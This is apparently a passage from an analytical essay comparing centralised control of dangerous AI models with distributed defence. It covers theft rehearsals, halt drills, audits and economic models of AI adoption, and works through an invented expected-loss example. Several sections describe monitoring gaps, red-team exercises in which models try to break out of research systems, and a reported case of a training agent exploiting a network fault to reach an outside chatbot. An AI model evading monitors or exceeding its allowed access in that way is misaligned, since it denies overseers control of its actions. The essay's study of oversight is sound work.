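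Every one of these alarms ended harmlessly, and the layers of checking may be why. Sagan's cases can't settle this, because nobody knows how close each one came to war. They do show that central ownership of the records isn't enough to expose faults, since an outsider reading the files decades later could see patterns that the commanders had missed or had not wanted to discuss. One possible remedy, modeled on NASA's reporting system for pilots, is to send reports of near misses to a body that does not command or punish the people who file them.

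### Rehearsing a theft

Operators who want to know whether somebody could steal a model can hire people to try. This produces evidence much faster than waiting for real attempts. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a success put the chance of success per attempt below about 1%, and operators can run that many in a year.

However, the risk over a year can exceed the ceiling for a single attempt. If ten equally skilled thieves each try once a year with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. The calculation also doesn't cover a thief who is better than the testers or uses a method they did not try.

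AI has made some of these rehearsals much cheaper. OpenAI continually sets teams of its strongest models to reach the internet or break through the boundaries of its research systems, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a news report on the company's safeguards in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. Such tests can keep pace with attackers' abilities better than an annual exercise. They test technical barriers better than they test people, since hired testers are not normally allowed to threaten an employee's family or spend ten years gaining a manager's trust, as a foreign intelligence service might.

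An exercise also has to surprise the defenders. In 2004 the inspector general of the US Department of Energy reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the attackers' plans the day before an exercise. The guards had done suspiciously well compared with a computer simulation, which helped to expose the cheating. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the plant's fences and reached the building that stores its weapons-grade uranium. Some cameras were broken, and guards were used to false alarms. The break-in was a near miss because the activists only wanted to protest, and it revealed more than the staged test had.

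### Faults that every tester misses

Testers find only the faults they think to look for or stumble upon. To estimate how many faults they have missed, two teams can search separately and compare their lists. Biologists use this method to count fish, and software engineers have borrowed it to count bugs.

Suppose Team A finds 20 faults, Team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A found 10 of Team B's 15, or two-thirds, so it has probably found about two-thirds of all the faults. That puts the total at 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still undiscovered.

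The estimate depends on the teams being independent. If they trained together, their shared assumptions can lead them to find and miss the same faults. Suppose all 15 faults that Team B found are also on Team A's list. The formula then gives a total of 20, which implies that none are left to find, although there may be 30 more of a kind that neither team considered.

OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 had a weakness of this sort. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its best models and their main training runs. It did not apply the same monitoring to every training run and test in which models could use tools. A rehearsal limited to the closely monitored work would also have left out the other runs and tests.

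Distributed defenders probably have an advantage in finding faults, because a thousand organisations with different habits are less likely to share every assumption. A central regime can get some of this benefit by hiring testers from different countries and professions, paying them for faults that nobody else has found, and keeping them from seeing each other's plans. It cannot easily hire people who doubt its purpose, although they might be the best at imagining how it could go wrong.

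### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

A stress test is used to look for weaknesses in a safeguard, while a drill shows whether people can use it in time. Halting an AI is a natural subject for drills.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, output stops too. This is sensible because an attacker or a faulty model gains nothing by just disabling the system. The delay comes from the way computers store permission to run, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero.

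But the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that, more than 250 times the 35 seconds. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

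Since August, the company's rule had been to send the most serious alerts to several teams at once, who were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert was of this kind, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allowed. A surprise drill could have found this problem without a real connection to the internet. Such drills would have to measure the whole time from the first suspicious act to the last output, and some would have to take place at night, on holidays, and when the job was expensive to interrupt.

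A halt test doesn't cover copies of a model outside the system, such as those a thief has taken or the company has published, because the switch can't reach them. The test also doesn't show that the people in charge would want to stop a model. A project's leaders might promptly halt a misbehaving model but never halt one that was helping them spy on a rival.

### Starting small

Operators can also test a regime where a failure would do little harm. They could guard a moderately dangerous model as if it could cause a catastrophe, let outsiders attack the safeguards, and use the regime for more powerful models only after it has withstood the attacks. The IAEA similarly ran field trials between 1991 and 1996, which gave it experience with remote monitoring and environmental sampling before the Additional Protocol made wider use of them.

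OpenAI used this approach in August, when it put its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Small trials are good at exposing ordinary faults, such as a wrong network setting or an unclear chain of command.

Small trials of a regime reveal less about faults that depend on the stakes. A foreign government may ignore a modest model but spend billions to steal a powerful one, which might also tempt an official who would never risk a career for the modest one. Larger models can also differ in ways that no smaller version reveals, so the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics over whether lessons transfer to more powerful models applies here too. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has already outpaced several ways of managing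 risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. A trial can therefore be out of date by the time the regime expands.

### What auditors can see

Outside auditors can find faults that the staff have stopped noticing or would rather not report. They can also certify a weak organisation, as happened with DigiNotar.

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued web certificates, the files browsers use to check that a site belongs to the organization it claims to represent. Browsers trusted hundreds of issuers, and any of them could vouch for almost any site. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to create more than 500 false certificates. The company noticed in July and cancelled the ones it found, but it missed one for Google and did not tell the public.

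In late August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a public forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of genuine keys for Google's sites. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate, so somebody had probably been reading many people's email. DigiNotar had passed outside audits, but the investigators found outdated software and weak passwords. They also found that some of the logs had been altered, and that these were stored on servers the intruder had taken over. The Dutch government took over the company's operations, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

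Engineers at Google responded with a system called Certificate Transparency, published as a technical specification in 2013. An issuer submits each certificate to logs that anyone can search. Each log combines all its entries into one short number, which would change if an old entry were altered or deleted. Observers can therefore detect tampering by comparing the numbers they have received. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging.

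The logs let a website's owner see a false certificate, though they don't prevent one. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, a much larger issuer, had created certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec said employees had made them for testing, and its first internal review counted 23 improper certificates. Outsiders soon found more, and Symantec's own count eventually passed 2,000.

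A central AI regime could copy part of this by publishing a tamper-evident record of every grant of access and every halt order, with secret details replaced by codes that a judge could later check. The browser's role would be harder to copy. Certificate issuers cannot quietly skip the log, because browsers they do not control reject unlogged certificates. An AI regime's operators would own the computers and could run a model without recording it, unless the chips could not run without a logged permission. The weekly signatures that Buterin proposes for AI chips would provide a similar but much cruder check.

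The audits now planned for AI companies are far more modest. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

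How much an audit reveals depends on whether the auditor can choose which records to examine, arrive unannounced and publish findings the company dislikes. The accord's controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could check them thoroughly without ever asking whether an executive had used a model to spy on a competitor. An Illinois bill requires a yearly outside audit of safeguards, CPO Magazine reports, but that audit would also deal mainly with security.

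Auditors also need a standard to audit against. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out an aspiration that developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, before they continue any major training run. It also says that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, an auditor may be able to confirm that a company followed its own plan, but not that the plan was good enough.

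### Testing the people in charge

Abuse is harder to rehearse than theft because the person being tested already has authorised access, but random checks can still find it. Suppose officials make 100,000 requests to a restricted model in a year and 100 of those requests are improper. An auditor who examines a random 1% of the requests, and recognises any improper ones among them, has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Examining 5% raises the chance to more than 99%.

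These figures no longer hold if the officials can keep requests out of the record or choose the sample, because the chance of finding anything could then be zero however many requests the auditor reads. Staged temptations avoid some of this difficulty. Police forces sometimes have a stranger hand an officer a wallet full of cash and see whether all of it reaches the station. A regime could arrange for a supposed friend to ask an inspector for a favour. This would reveal petty abuse among junior staff, but it would be less likely to catch the director, who would normally approve the programme and know when it was running.

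The problem is worse with capture, because plotters would behave well in every test until they no longer needed to. A hired team can test defenses against theft by really trying to take a file, but it can't test defenses against a coup by really trying to take over the regime, because a successful test would be a real coup.

Outsiders could still run some partial tests. They could order a halt that the leaders don't want and see whether they obey. They could also replace the director on a fixed date and cancel the old director's access the same day. Obedience would be only weak evidence of good faith, because a patient plotter would lose almost nothing by giving up a little power when the stakes are low. Refusal would be much more informative. North Korea deepened suspicion of itself when it turned away a special inspection. By contrast, South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had dismantled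 its nuclear weapons, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, so the IAEA could document the old programme in detail.

But a refusal works as a warning only if someone can still act on it. The failures in Iraq, in the Soviet Union and at DigiNotar all came to light through people the responsible organisation did not control: a victorious coalition, a defector and an email user with a different company's browser. A global regime that held all the dangerous models and employed everyone who understood them might have no such outsiders. The fifth premise is mostly wrong about theft but close to right about capture. Testing can't replace arrangements that keep some power and some records out of the operators' hands from the start.

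### What secrecy costs

A regime that guards dangerous models has good reasons for secrecy. For example, announcing a security fault before repairing it would help thieves. But secrecy also keeps out people who might notice faults.

Governments with strong suspicions about Iraq in the 1980s did not share them with the IAEA. A 1992 IAEA account explains that even after the war, what little additional information existed lay with national sources, and inspectors received edited versions of it. Separate organisations each held some of the information the IAEA needed, while the IAEA itself had almost none. A central AI regime could easily depend on intelligence agencies in the same way.

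Secrecy can also harm people outside the regime. If hired attackers find a new way into a guarded data centre, the same weakness may exist in hospitals and banks, whose owners would never hear of it. The regime could publish the fault after repairing its own systems, as software companies commonly do, but its staff would have to decide each time whether the details might help someone steal a model. They would be blamed for a theft but get little credit for preventing an attack on a hospital, so they would probably publish too little. Cleared inspectors from rival countries could press the regime to publish more, and they would have fewer reasons than its own staff to overlook an embarrassing fault.

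## When learning changes which arrangement does less harm

A central regime can learn from tests, and distributed defenders can learn from their failures, but both take time, and a terminal failure could happen first. So learning changes which arrangement does less harm only if it lowers the hazard soon enough and by enough.

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt AI when it does not yet know how harmful AI is. Their models don't address who controls AI, which is a separate question from pace, since one authority could release an AI to everybody in a week and a thousand independent companies could all decide to wait. But they do show when it is worth accepting some harm in order to learn.

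### Learning by using AI

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers harms that people discover only by using AI. AI's effects on schools and jobs are examples, since a laboratory can't reproduce a whole school system.

A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability *µ*, AI is harmful and also does damage *d* in each period. Since *d* is larger than *b*, nobody would want an AI they knew to be harmful. A discount factor *δ*, slightly below 1, makes the second period count a little less than the first. Full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

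Suppose the planner can reverse the adoption. A full trial brings *b* in the first period and does expected damage of *µd*. If the AI turns out to be harmful, the planner stops using it and gets nothing in the second period. If it turns out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − *µ*, the planner keeps it and gains another *b*, worth *δb* today. The trial breaks even when

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 0

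which gives

µ = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, a full trial is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below about 0.39. If the planner could not learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when that probability was below *b/d*, or 0.25. At a probability of 0.35, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second.

Gans's 2024 draft contains the same break-even equation but gives the threshold as *d* − *δb*, with a minus sign. That would raise the limit to 0.61, where the trial would lose about 1.1 on average, so the plus sign must be right.

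The result changes if the planner can't reverse adoption. After a full trial, the planner would know whether AI is harmful but would have to keep using it either way. A full trial is then better than never adopting AI only if the probability of harm is below 0.25, the same limit as without learning.

A smaller trial can still help, because the planner can stop adoption from spreading further. In the example, a partial trial is better than a full one once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.15. At a probability of 0.25, the best trial is half of full scale, and trials are still worthwhile at slightly higher probabilities.

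This supports the argument from learning when failures are bounded and people can reverse them, as when a company uses a bad hiring program, but not when failures are terminal. Gans's planner survives the first period and makes another decision in the second, even when adoption is irreversible. A terminal failure could leave nobody to make that second decision. The draft also separates the harms it studies, such as misinformation and lost jobs, from fears of a catastrophe caused by AGI.

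Gans's conclusion also depends on people having to use AI to learn about it. If they can learn as much in a laboratory, they have no reason to hurry adoption for the sake of learning. The fifth premise of the argument from learning, that a central regime can't get comparable information before it fails, concerns the same issue. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, draws the corresponding conclusion that a pause is worthwhile if people can learn about the harms during it.

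### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that evidence about a possible disaster arrives as time passes, however widely people use AI.

In their numerical example, AI initially has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 37% if one is coming and 100% if none is. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come has therefore fallen from 20% to about 8%.

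Half of the industries using AI when the disaster strikes will be unable to switch back, so it is best to adopt AI gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable AI does more damage when a disaster happens. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little, while irreversible damage loses a great deal. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than what AI lets them produce.

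The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts for real AI, whose abilities are growing much faster than a few per cent a year. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that early adoption might speed up learning, in which case it could be worth trying AI in a few industries first.

People probably learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both, and assume that developers can never reverse an expansion. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Among the policies they consider, this gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the developer privately knows or wants.

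Some side effects appear only after a long time. This is a problem for distributed defence if its main advantage is the number of failures it can learn from. A thousand defenders can produce a thousand failures in a month, but none of those will show an effect that takes ten years to appear. For example, having twice as many drivers try leaded petrol for one week would not have exposed its effects on the mind any sooner.

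### Trials that a regulator can end

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents another model, in which a regulator decides when a trial may become a full release. It shows that if the possible harm is uncertain enough, the regulator should first limit a new AI to a small group of users, then either approve it for everyone or withdraw it.

Small trials are efficient in this model because the first users provide the most information. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of users, a trial with a tenth of the users needed for certainty has a 32% chance of producing the information, with a tenth of the full trial's expected harm.

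Guerreiro and his co-authors find that taxes work less well than limits on the number of users, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual damage, and so releases its model too widely. A regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, but then developers would pretend to be pessimists. A limit on users works whatever the developer believes. Their real-world example of a limit is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 before any wider release.

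If a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that a trial has no value for learning. The regulator should approve only AIs whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. This is stricter than Gans's result, because a small irreversible trial stays small in Gans's model. A trial on a company's own computers may well stay small, but it may not if a few hundred testers can copy the model, and in that case the stricter rule seems safer.

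### An invented comparison over 50 years

None of these models compares central control with distributed defence, so the following example compares them over 50 years, using invented numbers that are not estimates of any real risk. A terminal failure causes 10,000 units of harm.

The central regime has no bounded failures and a terminal hazard of 0.1% a year, which never changes. Its expected loss is

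10,000 × (1 − 0.999^50) ≈ 488

The distributed defenders lose 10 units to bounded failures in the first year. They learn from these failures and reduce the losses by 20% every year, so the yearly losses are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and add up to about 50. Their terminal hazard starts at 0.2% a year, twice that of the central regime, because more people hold dangerous models.

Lessons from bounded failures reduce a fraction *s* of this terminal hazard, the transfer share, by 20% a year and leave the rest unchanged. Counting the first year as *t* = 0, the terminal hazard in year *t* is

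0.2% × [(1 − s) + s × 0.8^t]

If the lessons transfer fully (*s* = 1), the yearly hazards add up to about 1% over the 50 years. The expected loss from terminal failure is about 100, and the bounded losses bring the total to about 150. This is less than a third of the central regime's 488.

If the lessons don't transfer at all (*s* = 0), the terminal hazard stays at 0.2% a year. The expected loss from terminal failure is 10,000 × (1 − 0.998^50), or about 953, and the total expected loss is about 1,000. The defenders have almost eliminated their bounded failures, but the expected harm is still twice that of the central regime.

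The two arrangements do equal harm when the distributed defenders' expected loss from terminal failure is 488 − 50 = 438. This corresponds to a 4.4% chance of terminal failure over the 50 years, which requires the yearly hazards to add up to about 4.5%. The part that lessons can't remove adds 0.2% × 50 × (1 − *s*), and the part that they can remove adds 0.2% × 5 × *s*. Together these come to 10% − 9% × *s*, which equals 4.5% when *s* is about 0.61.

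This comparison is unfair to the central regime in assuming that its operators learn nothing for 50 years. If their tests instead cut the terminal hazard by 5% a year, the yearly hazards add up to about 1.85%, and the expected loss falls from 488 to about 183. Distributed defence then does less harm only if *s* is above about 0.96. The central operators improve much more slowly than the distributed defenders in this example, but they start from a lower hazard and suffer no bounded losses.

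### How far the answer depends on the numbers

Small changes to the example can reverse its result.

| Change to the original example | Central regime's expected loss | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 488 | 0.61 |
| The central hazard is really 0.2% a year | 953 | 0.06 |
| Tests cut the whole central hazard by 5% a year | 183 | 0.96 |
| Tests cut 60% of the central hazard by 5% a year and can't reduce the rest | 306 | 0.82 |
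| Distributed defenders improve by 10% a year instead of 20% | 488 | 0.75 |
| Distributed defenders improve by only 5% a year | 488 | None (they lose 547 even if *s* = 1) |
| The distributed terminal hazard starts at 1% a year | 488 | None (they lose 539 even if *s* = 1) |

The break-even value depends most on the central regime's hazard. If the operators believe this hazard is 0.1% a year and it is really 0.2%, the break-even value drops from 0.61 to 0.06, and the distributed arrangement does less harm even if its defenders learn almost nothing useful about terminal failure. Most of this change comes from the central regime losing its advantage of a lower starting hazard, rather than from learning.

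In the fourth row, part of the central regime's hazard is that its operators will seize permanent control, which tests are poor at detecting. If this risk makes up 40% of the hazard, tests are less useful than they seem, but the central regime still does less harm unless most of the lessons from bounded failures transfer.

The speed of learning matters even if *s* is 1. Defenders who improve by 5% a year suffer bounded losses of about 185 instead of 50, and their terminal hazard stays high for decades. With full transfer, lessons could eventually remove the whole hazard, but a terminal failure may happen first.

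For the same reason, which arrangement does less harm depends on how many years people count. With the original numbers and full transfer, the expected loss after five years is about 101 under distributed defence and about 50 under the central regime. The two totals draw level in year 15. Someone who expects the most dangerous period of AI to end within ten years should therefore prefer the central regime in this example, even if every lesson transfers.

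The break-even value depends little on how much harm a terminal failure is assumed to do. Raising that harm from 10,000 to a million lowers the break-even value only from 0.61 to 0.56. When the assumed harm is that large, the bounded losses hardly count, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which arrangement is less likely to have a terminal failure. People can therefore use the comparison without agreeing on how bad extinction would be.

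Nobody has measured *s* for AI, and the evidence from mines and refineries suggests that it varies greatly with the kind of failure. Values of 0.3 and 0.8 are both defensible. The original break-even value of 0.61 lies between them, so people could reasonably disagree about which arrangement does less harm even if they agreed on all the other numbers.

### When attackers learn and AI improves

The original example has a fixed danger that defenders gradually learn to reduce, but real attackers get better with practice, and AI gives them better tools.

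Suppose that attackers practise on badly protected defenders, and that this raises the distributed defenders' bounded losses and terminal hazard by 5% a year before counting repairs. Repairs cut the part that lessons can reduce by 20% a year, so that part falls by 16% a year overall. The rest grows by 5% a year and is about 11 times as large after 50 years. If the central hazard stays at 0.1%, the break-even value of *s* rises from 0.61 to 0.92.

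But better AI would also help people attack a central regime. If both hazards grow by 5% a year and the central operators learn nothing, their expected loss rises to almost 1,900, and the break-even value is about 0.53. If the central operators also cut their hazard by 5% a year through testing, they roughly cancel the growth, and the break-even value goes back up to 0.93. Faster AI progress therefore increases the advantage of whichever side repairs its weaknesses more quickly, and it increases the damage from any weakness that neither can repair.

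AI progress seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

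These figures measure abilities, and a model that is twice as capable is not necessarily twice as dangerous. But the figures show how defenders could fall behind. Suppose defenders reduce their weaknesses by 20% a year. If an advance in AI that used to take a year now takes six months, they reduce their weaknesses by only about 11% per advance. They can keep up if AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up research, but they often have to wait for a hospital to install a repair or a government to change a rule.

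The horizon could also be short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz also lists ways this could be wrong, including errors in the estimates and a decision by the laboratories to stop. If it is right, distributed defenders would have far less than the 15 years they need to catch up in the example. Central operators would also have little time for testing, so the starting hazards would matter more than either group's rate of learning.

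METR's work also reveals a conflict between sharing lessons and slowing AI down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when it was written down in advance and there is extensive internal data.

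### Learning before the next advance

The comparison above treats the terminal hazard as accumulating each year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this "state hazard", which comes from having a powerful AI in the world, and distinguishes it from "step hazard", which comes from building a more powerful one whose properties nobody knows yet. If developers take twice as long to reach a given level of ability, the total step hazard is the same, but the state hazard has twice as long to accumulate. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

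Gan works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. A regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard but delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap.

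To meet the cap, the developer must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all of its computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 months. The developer has 30 months at most, so the two promises are compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. In practice it would have to be somewhat more productive, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models.

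One policy is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so less is lost by waiting than it might seem. A developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

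A central regime would need to learn this way, without waiting for bounded failures. A single project could decide to spend months on safety research before continuing, whereas competing developers would each have to trust the others to do the same. But Gan assumes that safety knowledge gained now will still protect later, stronger models. Distributed defenders face the same uncertainty about whether what they learn will transfer, and moving the research into a guarded laboratory doesn't remove it. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

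### Mixed arrangements

A society could combine the two arrangements by having a central authority hold only the few most dangerous models, while hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers protect themselves and report their failures.

In the invented example, suppose this keeps the terminal hazard at the central regime's starting level of 0.1% a year. The ordinary defenders still suffer 50 units of bounded losses, and the central authority applies whatever it learns from them. The mixed arrangement then does less harm than a central regime that learns nothing when *s* is above about 0.12. With *s* = 0.3, its expected loss is about 409, compared with 488 for that central regime.

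Even this is too strict. Hospitals would have break-ins under a central regime as well, since guarding the most dangerous AI models doesn't stop ordinary crime. If the bounded losses are the same under both arrangements, any useful lesson from them is a gain. A central regime would miss that gain if it ignored other people's failures.

However, the mixed arrangement shares some weaknesses of central control, because the authority's staff could still seize power or keep their best lessons secret.

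Gans's work suggests two other ways to combine the arrangements. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends running more small experiments while people can still limit the damage. A central authority could permit many such experiments without running them itself. Gans's draft also favours funding several different designs of AI, because a regulator that discovers a harmful design needs a safer one to switch to. A single project that put all its effort into one design might find it dangerous and have no alternative.

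People can also reduce damage without learning anything from failures. Hospitals that keep good backups lose less in a break-in, whatever caused it. In Gans's reversible case, such precautions and learning by use are substitutes, because there is less reason to discover a harm early if it will do little damage. Many of the defences Buterin recommends, such as air filters and secure phones, reduce damage in this way, so the case for them doesn't depend on *s*.

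Some safeguards work by slowing a failure down. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers AI agents that can make an instant, irreversible commitment. If the rate of catastrophic commitments is Λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Neither monitoring the agents while they work nor reviewing the catastrophe afterwards lowers that chance. A mandatory delay before each transaction becomes final does lower it, because someone then has time to cancel the transaction. A central authority could require similar delays before anyone copies a dangerous model or gives an agent new powers. Some failures that would have been terminal would then become near misses that people could learn from.

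### The conditions for each side to win

The invented comparison reduces to a simple rule when all the hazards are small. Let *N* be the number of years and *H* the sum of the central regime's yearly terminal hazards. Let *h* be the distributed defenders' terminal hazard in the first year, and *B/C* their total bounded losses divided by the cost of a terminal failure. Finally, let *L* be the sum of the yearly fractions of the removable hazard that remain as the defenders learn. In the example these fractions are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so *L* is 5. Distributed defence does less harm when

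s > (Nh + B/C − H) / ((N − L)h)

With the original numbers, this is (0.1 + 0.005 − 0.05) / 0.09, or 0.61.

If *H* is greater than *Nh* + *B/C*, distributed defence does less harm even when *s* is zero. In the example, this happens when the central hazard averages more than about 0.21% a year. Someone who thinks a central regime would very likely become a dictatorship would put the hazard above that level, and so can favour distributed defence without the argument from learning.

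If *H* is less than *Lh* + *B/C*, central control does less harm even when every lesson transfers, because the distributed defenders do too much harm while learning. In the example, this happens when the central hazard averages less than about 0.03% a year. It can also happen with a higher central hazard if *h* is large because a single theft from any of many holders would be terminal, or if *L* is large because repairs are slow.

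Learning can change which arrangement does less harm only between these limits. For it to favour distributed control, defenders must quickly repair weaknesses that could also lead to a terminal failure. If central operators test their safeguards honestly and act on the results, distributed defence has to meet a higher standard, but only for the kinds of failure that tests can cover.

In the example, the limits are 0.03% and 0.21% a year. Twenty years without a catastrophe could not show whether a central regime's hazard was below both limits, between them or above both.
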